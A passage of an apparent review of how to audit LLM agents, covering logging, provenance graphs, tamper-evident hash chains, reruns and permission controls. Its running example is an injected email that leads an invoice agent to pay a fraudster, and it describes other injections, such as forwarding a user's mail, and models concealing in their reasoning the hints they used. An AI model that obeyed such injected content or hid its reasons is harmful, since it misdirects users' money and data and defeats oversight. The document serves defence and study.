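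Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it happened, and *ν* is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule. *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is whatever protects the record against alteration. Each item needs a different kind of evidence, so the paper's definition of auditability has five conditions.

### Five conditions and their measures

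| Condition | Question about the payment | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the needed fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | What else happened in the run? | Share of phases observed; amount of the run that fell in unobserved phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
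| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind it? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the record? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

Suppose four actions in the run mattered: the agent opened the email, looked up the supplier, changed the bank details and made the payment. The payment system's log contains only the payment, so its coverage is 25 per cent. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a payment (supplier, amount, time, destination account and invoice number) and the log keeps the first three, its fidelity is 60 per cent. A log that recorded only the tool name for every call would have full coverage but almost no fidelity.

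A phase is a part of a run, such as a retry, an approval or a handover to another agent. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary message or found a way round the check. The second measure is included because a log that misses one phase in ten scores 90 per cent whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand.

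A run counts as auditable when a specific seven of the ten measures pass thresholds set for the deployment. The other three (discovery delay, chain length and verification time) don't count towards this because they measure how slow or laborious an audit would be, and a slow audit can still reach a verdict.

### A rule the record cannot decide

Suppose the company has a rule that a payment to a changed account needs prior approval. Nian and colleagues call this a structural rule, meaning that a program can check it from recorded fields. "Pay only valid invoices" is not structural, and their framework doesn't cover it. Written out for a program, the approval rule might read:

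Every payment to a replacement account has an earlier approval for the same supplier and account.

Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks the information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a required field is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. They call this "not a deep result, but a consequential one", and the proof takes only a few lines because they define a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all in the record.

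| What the record contains | Verdict on the 10.14 payment |
|---|---|
| Supplier, amount and time of each payment | Undecidable, because the destination account is missing |
| The same, with destination accounts and the ledger's history of changes | Undecidable, because there are no approvals |
| The same, with the supplier and time of each approval | Undecidable if supplier 4471 has an approval, since it may concern a new address |
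| The same, with the account that each approval covers | Complied if a matching approval came first, otherwise violated |

More entries of the first kind would not change the first verdict. In the last verdict, the missing approval proves a violation only if the log would have recorded an approval had someone given one. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with phases. Their measure can't distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase.

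Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict. It would make the rule undecidable without approval records, but an auditor could tell without them that the 10.16 payment complied, because it went to an account that had not changed. The proposition is also too weak to guarantee a verdict. A field counts as present if any relevant step has it, so a log would pass even if it recorded the destination account for one payment but not for the disputed one. The proposition is probably most useful before deployment, when an operator can write down the rules, list the fields each one needs and check that the log has a place for them.

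Real logs often lack the information an audit needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran an automatic rule checker on existing records of agent runs. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. The checker caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs because the records didn't show that someone had approved an action.

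### Linking the payment to the email

A record with every field the rule needs may still not show where the false account number came from. An execution-provenance graph can record this by representing a run as nodes joined by labelled links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works and proposes a common vocabulary for such graphs.

The graph has two kinds of node. Evidence units are pieces of content, such as an email, a ledger entry or an argument in a tool call. Execution units are events with an actor and a time, such as a step by the model or the tool call itself. The graph gives a call, its arguments and its result separate nodes, so it can link an argument to its source, whereas a flat log might put all three on one line. The graph has nine types of link, and six matter most here.

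| Link in the £1,840 case | Type | How an auditor can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A model step read the email | Use | The agent's software records it |
| That step produced an account number as an argument | Generate | The agent's software records it |
| The account number came from the email | Derive | By comparing the two texts |
| The new bank details replaced the old ones | Update | The ledger keeps both versions |
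| The payment call read the new details | Use | The payment software records it |
| Without the email, the agent would have left the details alone | Depend on | By experiment |
| The email justified the change | Support | A person or a model judges it, and here it did not |

The auditor starts at the payment and follows the links back through the bank details, the ledger change and the account number to the email. The derive link is strong here because the email is the only text in the context window that contains those digits. It would be much weaker for a £40 delivery charge, since the figure 40 could appear in many texts.

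The graph's use links overstate influence because a model step reads everything in its window. If the window holds thirty texts, the graph has thirty use links into the decision to change the bank details, most of them irrelevant. Wang and colleagues stress that more detailed logging can't show which texts mattered, because that requires experiments such as rerunning the step without the email. They would rather spend an auditing budget on the ability to replay steps than on more detailed logs.

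Influence is also different from support. The email led to the payment without justifying it, just as a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. An honest supplier's email about a new bank account would produce exactly the same use, generate, derive and update links. The graph can therefore lead an auditor to the email quickly, but someone still has to phone the supplier to check whether the new account is real.

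*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph, Agent-BOM, that also covers what the agent was built from. It is named after the bill of materials that lists a piece of software's components. One layer contains the fairly stable parts, including models, tools, prompts and long-term memory. The other contains what happened during a run, from inputs and goals to decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which version of a tool an action used.

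An auditor searches this graph in four stages: find a suspicious node, trace it back to its source, trace it forward to its effects, and check attributes such as permission and confirmation along the path. The forward search is especially useful after a fraud, because an auditor who has found the email can then look for every other payment that used the changed details. Li and colleagues built graphs from live runs of OpenClaw and reconstructed four staged attacks, including one that worked through memory across sessions. These cases show that the method can work, but there are too few of them to estimate how often a graph would contain a wrong link.

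Agent-BOM includes the model's reasoning among its nodes, which makes the path easier to read but less reliable. Wang and colleagues class any link taken from an agent's own account as "declared", their weakest grade, because the account can include sources that didn't affect the decision and omit ones that did. If the invoice agent's reasoning mentions the supplier's contract, the auditor still needs to check whether the agent opened it.

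### Recording text as it moves

In the earlier memory example, the invoice agent saved a note from an email on Monday and relied on it to pay an invoice on Thursday. In a log of tool calls, the email and the payment would both look ordinary, and nothing would connect them.

Shah and Kathrotia argue that the important failures in long-running agents happen when text moves from one place to another. The harness, their term for all the code that runs between the model's outputs, moves text among the context window, the session transcript, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment. They identify eight kinds of transfer: reading from the environment, assembling the context window, shortening it, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, undoing earlier steps, and delegating to another agent.

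In state-transfer auditing, the harness writes a record at every transfer. Each record identifies the text that went in and the text that came out, labels the source and trustworthiness of each, and includes the time, any approval in force and the result of any checks. The record of Thursday's payment would identify the note among the texts in the context window. The record of how the window was assembled would identify the memory entry, and the record of Monday's memory write would identify the email and its label as untrusted.

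Text can also disappear in a transfer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that shorten a context window kept an average of 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If a clerk tells the agent to query any invoice without an order number and the harness later drops that instruction, a log of tool calls won't show why the agent stopped querying those invoices. Merging memories can also remove the limits on a source's authority, so that a stranger's claim later looks like an established fact. In another study they cite, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

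The harness must write the source labels, because anyone can write "source: company ledger" in an email. In the replay study, a single planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it prevented these misses.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them harmless and half with one of six kinds of planted fault. Using their full records, they detected 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs and identified the step where the fault began in the same share, with no false alarms. Using a log of tool calls, they detected 16.7 per cent, or 20 of 120 faulty runs, which is also the number of runs with each kind of fault. The gap depends heavily on the choice of faults, and the researchers chose ones that their own records were designed to reveal.

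A more informative comparison removes different parts of the records in their system. Without the links between source and output, the records identified the right step in only 48.3 per cent of faulty runs. Removing approvals and the identifiers needed to undo steps cleanly reduced the figure to 65 per cent, and removing the record of what changed when text was shortened or merged reduced it to 83.3 per cent. Keeping track of where each text came from therefore mattered most, at least for these faults. The records also added little overhead, averaging 524 bytes each and typically taking less than a tenth of a millisecond to write, although the full texts need separate storage. The researchers have not yet tried the method on agents in production.

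### Chained and signed records

An auditor also needs some assurance that nobody edited the record after the payment. The usual method is a hash chain. Each entry *e* receives a hash *h*, calculated from the entry itself together with the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *e*ᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard function for calculating hashes. If someone later changes the account number in the second entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection as level 0 if there is none, level 1 if the record only allows additions, level 2 if it is hash-chained, and level 3 if it is digitally signed. A signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

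A hash chain alone doesn't protect a log from someone who controls the whole database, because that person can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, lets operators store a copy of the latest hash somewhere they don't control or that can't be changed. If someone then rewrites the chain, it no longer matches the copy. Signing an old log helps less, since a signature added three weeks after a payment can't reveal changes made during those three weeks.

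The same design partly resolves the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. Each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. But if the erased text included the destination account, an auditor can no longer determine whether that payment followed the approval rule, even though the chain is intact.

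Hash chains also fail to reveal entries missing from the end, because a shortened chain is still valid. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this on a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and records each decision. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it. The record lost seven decisions that the program had already sent out, at least one in each run, yet every chain still passed verification. An agent could have made a payment based on any of those decisions.

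The remedy is to save the record first and answer afterwards. With that setting, Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure over 70 runs and about 156,000 requests, and found that every answered request had a record. If the program could not save a decision, it gave no permission. Saving first limited the program to about 58 decisions a second for each customer on a laptop, far more than an invoice agent needs. However, an entry that allows a payment doesn't prove that the payment took place, because 4,548 decisions reached the agent's software after its two-second deadline and another 287 never reached it.

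Omissions can also occur without a crash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that chains agents' actions and can store their fingerprints on a public ledger, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers omitted or invented 28 entries in a log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A log kept outside the harness revealed all 28, but a hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none because the account was already false when the harness chained it.

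An intact record can still be false, since a signed log would protect the false bank details just as well as the real ones. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a stored fingerprint can show that a record existed and has not changed, but doesn't automatically prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the contents are correct.

### What the supporting experiments measured

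Nian and colleagues support their case with work from their own research group: a code scanner, a program that checks tool calls, and a method for identifying which agent wrote a text. They acknowledge that they have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads an agent's code and settings without running them. It looks for tools that pass unchecked input to dangerous operations, passwords left in files and MCP servers with excessive permissions. On the team's own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. The paper also reports that a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

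The scan measured these projects' security and didn't examine what they record, but it gives some reason to expect poor records. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, but security and good records don't always go together. Separate software can log every call to a badly written tool, and a secure tool may log nothing.

Also, not every finding is a flaw. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. When the team scanned OpenClaw with a later version, automatic sorting set aside 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad access, so the proportion may differ in the other six projects. *AgentLens* (2026), an independent study, reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. A scanner that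 doesn't run the code can't determine whether the model would ever call a vulnerable tool, or whether another check would stop the call.

The second piece of evidence is Aegis, the program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks the text in each call for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

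Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but even if they were a random sample of real attacks, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The attacks were in fact curated, and nobody revised them after seeing what Aegis blocked. Aegis might well have let the £1,840 payment through, since a call with a supplier number and an amount contains no suspicious text. It would also wrongly stop at least one call in 38 per cent of 40-call tasks, if each call has an independent 1.2 per cent chance of a false alarm.

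For auditing, the records Aegis keeps matter more than its blocking. Aegis signs and chains these records with no noticeable delay, which is good evidence that keeping them is practical for an operator, regardless of how many attacks Aegis would stop.

In the third case, the logs are gone and only the text remains. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose particular words. Readers don't notice the change, but an auditor with the keys can score successive stretches of text against each one to find where one agent's writing ends and another's begins. With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of the tokens to the right agent.

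Finding out which agent caused a failure was much harder. In transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed, existing methods identified the responsible agent at most 4.2 per cent of the time. The keys raised this to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, so an auditor who relied on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

The method also works only if every agent's operator installed it beforehand. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. If an email disclosed customer records, the method could show which agent wrote the paragraph containing them. It would help little with the £1,840 payment, because a supplier number and an amount are probably too short to carry a signal, and the auditor already knows which agent paid.

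### Are five conditions enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that any proposed sixth condition either reduces to one of the five or only limits how an operator can meet them. Timeliness, for example, is part of the delay measure under policy checkability. Privacy restricts what evidence a company may keep, but isn't itself evidence. They acknowledge that they haven't formally proved the list is complete. The reporting form they propose for agent systems has a sixth question, about what happens when logs are missing.

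Completeness, which seems to belong under action recoverability, is a harder case than timeliness or privacy. Action recoverability includes the share of relevant actions in the record, and an auditor who has only the record can't calculate that share without knowing how many actions took place. If the agent made two payments to the false account and the log lost one, the record would contain half the payments but look complete. Nian and colleagues define accountability as something an auditor can establish from the record alone. *Auditable Claims* argues that the record alone can't support a finding of compliance, because a record that omits a violation looks the same as the record of a run with no violations. The auditor needs a second source that the operator and the agent don't control, such as the bank's statement of every payment from the account.

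Proving a violation takes less evidence. According to *Auditable Claims*, one authenticated action and a complete list of permissions can be enough. An auditor with an authenticated record of a payment to a changed account and a complete list of approvals could show that the agent broke the approval rule, while knowing almost nothing else about that morning. Nian and colleagues say that a defensible verdict requires all five conditions. That seems right for a full explanation but too demanding for a finding that something went wrong.

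Even when all five conditions hold, the verdict can omit the most important fact. Suppose the agent had asked a clerk to approve the new bank details and had paid after the clerk agreed. A signed record contains every action and phase. The approval came before the payment, and the chain of responsibility runs from the payment tool to the agent to the clerk. The verdict is that the payment complied with the rule and the clerk authorised it, with no mention of the stranger who supplied the account number.

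The framework can include the stranger in the chain of responsibility but doesn't require an auditor to look for one. Nian and colleagues allow the chain to become a graph when several components influenced an outcome. An operator could also add a rule that account numbers must come from a signed contract, which would make the source a required field. In both cases, someone has to realize before the payment that the source might matter. Shah and Kathrotia's records include the source of every text whether or not a rule requires it, which makes them a safer basis for auditing an agent that reads strangers' email.

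Most of the measures are also averages over a run, whereas the verdict concerns one action. A log that covers 99 per cent of 1,000 payments omits ten, and if a redirected agent can influence which ones, they may be the ones the audit needs. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and offer no guidance on choosing them. For payments, an operator can reasonably insist on 100 per cent and check the log against the bank statement every month. This is harder for the emails the agent read, because the only comparable list is the email provider's access log, if the provider keeps one.

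## Can an auditor show that untrusted content caused an action?

The invoice agent opened an email with false bank details, then paid £1,840 into the wrong account. To blame the email, an auditor has to establish that the agent read it, that it influenced the payment, and that it had no authority to determine where the money went. A good log shows that the agent read the email. Establishing influence requires knowing what the agent would have done without the email, which no log records. Whether the email had authority depends on the company's rules and the clerk's request, so the auditor can't determine that by studying the model.

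Outside content often influences legitimate actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the transfer because the agent needs the number to pay Alice, but the tool has no authority to choose a different recipient. If text in the result led the agent to pay Mallory instead, the result would also have influenced the transfer, but without authority.

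### Right answers on bad evidence

An agent can also take the correct action based on evidence that had no authority. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent whose user wants a contract sent to Alice. The context window contains the result of a trusted directory lookup, plus an out-of-date memory and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may still write to Alice, and an auditor who checks only the outcome would find nothing wrong. But if the lookup fails next time, the memory or the note may determine who gets the contract. If the lookup had failed and the note happened to give Alice's real address, the contract would have reached her only because the untrusted note was accurate.

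Authority also varies from one part of an action to another, so Liao and colleagues label each piece of context separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. A piece is valid for a decision if its source may determine that decision and it supports the right answer. It is invalid if its source has no such authority and it supports a different answer. Nearly everything else is neutral. The out-of-date address is neutral for the choice of tool, because it has no bearing on whether to send an email, but invalid for the recipient, where it conflicts with the right address.

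The researchers wrote 250 tasks and adapted another 200 from two existing sets of agent tests. Each of the 450 tasks has eight removable pieces of context and three decisions (one choice of tool and two arguments), which makes 1,350 decisions and 10,800 labels in total.

### Changing only the stated source

In the main test, the researchers add one sentence to a task's context in two versions. The wording and position stay the same, but one version marks the sentence as trusted and current, and the other marks it as untrusted and external. In one task, the right action is to exchange some items, and the added sentence calls for cancelling the order instead. A second pair, built the same way, uses a sentence that supports the right action.

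The researchers first measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to a token of that answer, the score adds up the log-odds of all its tokens:

score = Σ log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

A competing sentence lowered the score by 2.079 on average when labelled trusted and by 1.098 when labelled untrusted, so it kept about half its effect under the untrusted label. Suppose the answer is a single token and the odds in its favour start at 80 to 1. The trusted version would cut them to about 10 to 1, and the untrusted version to about 27 to 1. The model would usually give the right answer in either case, so evidence can influence a decision without changing it.

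The researchers then had five models produce complete actions. Changing the label altered the tool or argument under audit in 5.4 per cent of cases with a competing sentence and 1.7 per cent with a supporting one. These changes were not necessarily errors. With a competing sentence, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong answer in 4.0 per cent of cases and made a right answer wrong in 1.2 per cent, so the models were mostly right to discount the untrusted source.

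Error rates give a better idea of the harm. When the prompts explained which sources had authority, the models got 6.7 per cent of decisions wrong before the researchers added a sentence, and 9.5 per cent with an untrusted competing sentence. Without that explanation, the error rate with an untrusted competing sentence was 14.9 per cent. The average across models is a poor guide to any particular agent, because changing the label on a competing sentence altered under 1 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 15 per cent of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's.

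### Removing the valid evidence

The second test is closer to the failed directory lookup. It compares three versions of the same context: the full version, one with a single valid piece removed, and one with that piece and all the invalid pieces removed. In a baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference called for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags with the full context and four once the researchers removed the user's authorisation. When they also removed the old preference, it chose two again.

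This sequence of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5 to 4.1 per cent across four models. It links the error to the invalid material as a group but doesn't identify which piece was responsible, because the last version removes every piece at once. Some of the reduced contexts may also no longer contain enough information to determine the right answer, in which case the model could only guess.

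Liao and colleagues scored the models on all 256 combinations of the eight pieces to find which pieces were responsible. Combinations with invalid material stood out when much of the other evidence was missing, but not when the context was nearly complete. An auditor usually starts with a complete context window, where this analysis would help least.

The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The scoring needs token probabilities, so the tests mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only a text label identified the source, and a stranger can type "trusted" in an email. A real agent may receive that email through a channel that marks it as a tool result, and models may respond differently to the channel's marking than to a text label.

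The labels are open to dispute. Three outside annotators agreed with one another on 67 per cent of them, or 85 per cent when they judged only whether a piece was invalid. Their consensus matched the researchers' labels 79 per cent of the time. If trained people with a written guide disagree this often, a company and its supplier could easily disagree about whether an email had the authority to settle a payment.

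### Influence as a sign of attack

Some defences measure how much outside text influences an action and treat strong influence as a warning sign. Ahad and colleagues tested such a measure on 24 matched cases. In each case, they moved one value the action needed, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result, and left the action unchanged. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both of the models used to calculate it.

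Actions with an unauthorised recipient looked more suspicious overall, but on average the harmless change of source moved the score more than the change of recipient. A threshold set to flag none of the authorised actions missed 75 per cent of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 62.5 per cent with the other. The researchers wrote the unauthorised actions themselves, so these aren't detection rates for real attacks. The result still matters to an auditor because an honest supplier's email also influences a payment.

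Checking influence, source and the user's goal together may still not be enough. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) describe a coding agent choosing between two software packages. The publisher of one package falsely states in its description that the other is no longer under development. The description contains no instruction, comes from a legitimate source and is supposed to influence the choice, and the user asked the agent to install a package. The false claim decided the choice in all 72 test cases, and it still did so when the researchers labelled each description with its publisher's name. On 13 further models, the false claim succeeded about half the time, ranging from never to almost always.

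Louck and colleagues propose asking whether the speaker has standing, meaning the right to make a claim about that subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor's has been discontinued. An auditor can often check standing without knowing whether the claim is true. In the £1,840 case, the real supplier has standing to announce its new bank account and a stranger doesn't, so the auditor first needs to know who sent the email.

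### Rerunning the decision

The direct way to test influence is to run the agent again without the suspect content. The auditor has to remove only the disputed sentence from the email. Deleting the whole email would prove little, because that would also remove the invoice and leave the agent with nothing to pay.

A rerun of the whole task is also hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses reruns to improve how agents manage their context, describes a narrower test. The test keeps the history up to one decision fixed, edits only the model's input at that point, and compares repeated samples of the next action with and without the edit.

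Suppose the invoice agent paid a £40 delivery charge without querying it, after reading a sentence that called such charges routine. The auditor samples the decision 200 times with the sentence and 200 times without it. The agent pays 180 times with it and 60 times without, which is 90 per cent against 30. The sentence clearly has an effect, but the agent might have made this particular payment anyway. If *p*₁ is the rate with the sentence and *p*₀ the lower rate without it, the probability that the payment depended on the sentence lies between

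(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ and (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

with the upper figure capped at 1. Here that means between 67 and 78 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. More reruns would make the two rates more precise, but they wouldn't close the gap between the bounds.

The false bank details are an easier case. The account number appears only in the email, so an auditor can establish influence about as well by comparing the texts as by doing a rerun.

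Reruns also need a control, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try even if the auditor changes nothing. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop by replacing one action in each. They let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, then subtracted the original action's success rate from the replacement's. The highest-scoring model improved the success rate by 51 percentage points, and no model repaired five of the failures. A successful repair identifies a point where the agent could still have recovered, which may come well after it read the text that misled it.

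Rerunning the agent from an early step can also make that step seem important when it had nothing to do with the failure, because the agent makes all the later choices again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. In an example with an injected demand for a refund, this is the step where the agent decides to give the refund, just before the call that issues it. Having a model read the record and pick out the step that caused the failure is much less reliable. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 per cent on one standard test.

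An agent's environment may not replay exactly even when the agent's actions are fixed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. With the original settings reconstructed as far as possible, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

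Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text about expiring login tokens, and 66 of the 71 runs still ended with the right database changes and test results under the original settings. A match can also be misleading. In one case, two replays agreed on everything the researchers had checked, but the same next call wrote different data in each because their random-number generators were in different states. An auditor who reports a faithful replay should therefore list what they compared.

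### AgentSentry's reruns during the task

These experiments are easier to run while the agent is working, because its exact state is still available. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that does this. Whenever a tool returns something, the defence saves the agent's state before the next action. It then has the model propose that action under up to four conditions, using the saved tool results and without carrying anything out.

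| | Content as the tool returned it | Suspect passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request in place | The action the agent is about to take | Does the agent still propose that action? |
| A fixed question in its place | The action, if any, that the content calls for | Does that action disappear? |

AgentSentry uses a fixed question to check whether the returned content contains attempts to direct the agent, then removes the passages identified in the answer. If the agent no longer proposes its action without those passages, even though the user's request is still there, the action depended on them. AgentSentry then continues the task from the cleaned content.

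In one test of AgentSentry, a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's email. At each check, AgentSentry compared the agent's next action with and without the suspect passages. At the first two checks, the agent proposed looking up a contact and creating a lunch appointment, whether or not the passages were present. At the third, it proposed reading the user's unread mail only when they were present. An auditor with a saved record of these checks could identify the step at which the injection took effect.

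With this defence, none of 949 attacks in an updated version of AgentDojo succeeded against any of three models. In longer tasks, where the injected text took effect many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked with AgentSentry in place, and both gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry removes instructions but doesn't judge whether a plausible detail is true. An email that states a new bank account may contain nothing for it to remove, so it could easily miss the £1,840 fraud.

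The published tests used one rerun per condition, with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. A hosted model's output can still vary under these settings, so an auditor would want more than one rerun per condition. The comparison also requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time a supplier complains.

### The agent's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor will likely look there for an explanation. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether this reasoning shows what changed a model's answer. Researchers added a hint to a question and, when the model used it, checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

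*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An operator who keeps only an agent's final messages would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

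The type of hint matters too. In a 2026 replication with 11 models, Dhoot compared simple hints, which gave the answer outright, with difficult ones, which the model had to calculate. The models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. They seldom followed the difficult ones, and when they did, they usually wrote out the working. Copying an account number from an email takes no calculation, so it is probably closer to following a simple hint. But these experiments used exam questions, and an agent handling payments may explain itself more or less fully.

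The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If the invoice agent's reasoning mentions the email, the auditor has a good lead, but the email may have influenced the payment even if the reasoning never mentions it. Honest reasoning may also repeat the attacker's claim, for example that the supplier has changed banks.

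### Evidence from a single incident

An auditor usually has one payment to explain and no matched cases to compare it with. The methods for doing this differ in what they require and in how much an auditor can establish with them.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish about one action |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | A record of what entered the context window | That the agent had the content before it when it acted |
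| Comparing texts | The saved context window and the tool call | Where a value came from, if it appears in only one place |
| Changing the stated source | The saved context and the same model | How much the model's choice depends on who it is told is speaking |
| Removing valid evidence | The same, with a label for each piece of context | Whether a correct action would have gone wrong if a trusted source had failed |
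| Repeated reruns of one decision | The exact context and the same model | A range for the probability that the content made the difference |
| AgentSentry's checks | A snapshot saved during the run | Whether the action depended on suspect instructions, and at which step |
| Stated reasons | The saved reasoning | A lead to check against the other evidence |

None of these methods can show whether the content had authority. To determine that, the auditor needs a rule that was in force before the payment, a record of what the user asked for and, in a case like this one, the sender's identity. Wang and colleagues' provenance graph can organise the evidence, but someone still has to supply the rule.

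With a complete record, an auditor can make a strong case that the £1,840 email caused the agent's action. The log shows that the agent read the email, the account number appears nowhere else, and the real supplier can confirm that it never sent the message. The £40 delivery charge is harder to judge. The auditor can say that the sentence about routine charges probably changed what the agent did, but if the charge was genuine and the company had no rule about delivery charges, there may be no violation to report.

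## What limits can be placed on an agent that reads untrusted content?

Training a model to rank instructions helps only when the model detects an injection, but other controls work even when it doesn't. For example, if the payment software blocks payments to any newly changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, the £1,840 stays in the bank even if a false email deceives the invoice agent.

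Operators often write such limits down without enforcing them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that agents load from a project's folder, which found that between 84 and 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. Such a rule is only text in the context window, where injected instructions can compete with it.

### Least privilege at every call

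Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. The invoice agent has to read the invoice mailbox and the ledger, but it doesn't need to read the rest of the company's mail or edit suppliers' bank details. Removing its permission to edit bank details would have stopped the £1,840 fraud, because the agent could not have saved the false account number. A clerk would then have to enter every genuine change, but suppliers seldom change banks. Removing its permission to send email would disrupt its work more, since it could no longer ask a supplier about a £40 delivery charge.

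An invoice agent needs permission to pay. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The operator therefore needs to check each call as well as the account. A fixed rule might allow payments only against an open order, and only up to the order's value plus £50. But fixed rules have to suit every task the agent may receive, so they usually allow more than any one task needs.

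*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of tool calls permitted for that task, with conditions on their arguments. Ordinary software then blocks any call that matches no rule on the list. Aegis, described earlier, also sits between the model and its tools.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs in an email from Alice. At first the list of permitted tools allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted on the chat service Slack, so the model that maintains the list proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The model reads this too, and may propose adding the tool for sending email.

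Progent therefore doesn't let the model widen its own permissions. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that a list *P* permits, the software applies a new list *P*′ automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

which a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) can determine. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting the operator has chosen. Only 6 per cent of the changes in Progent's tests on AgentDojo needed it.

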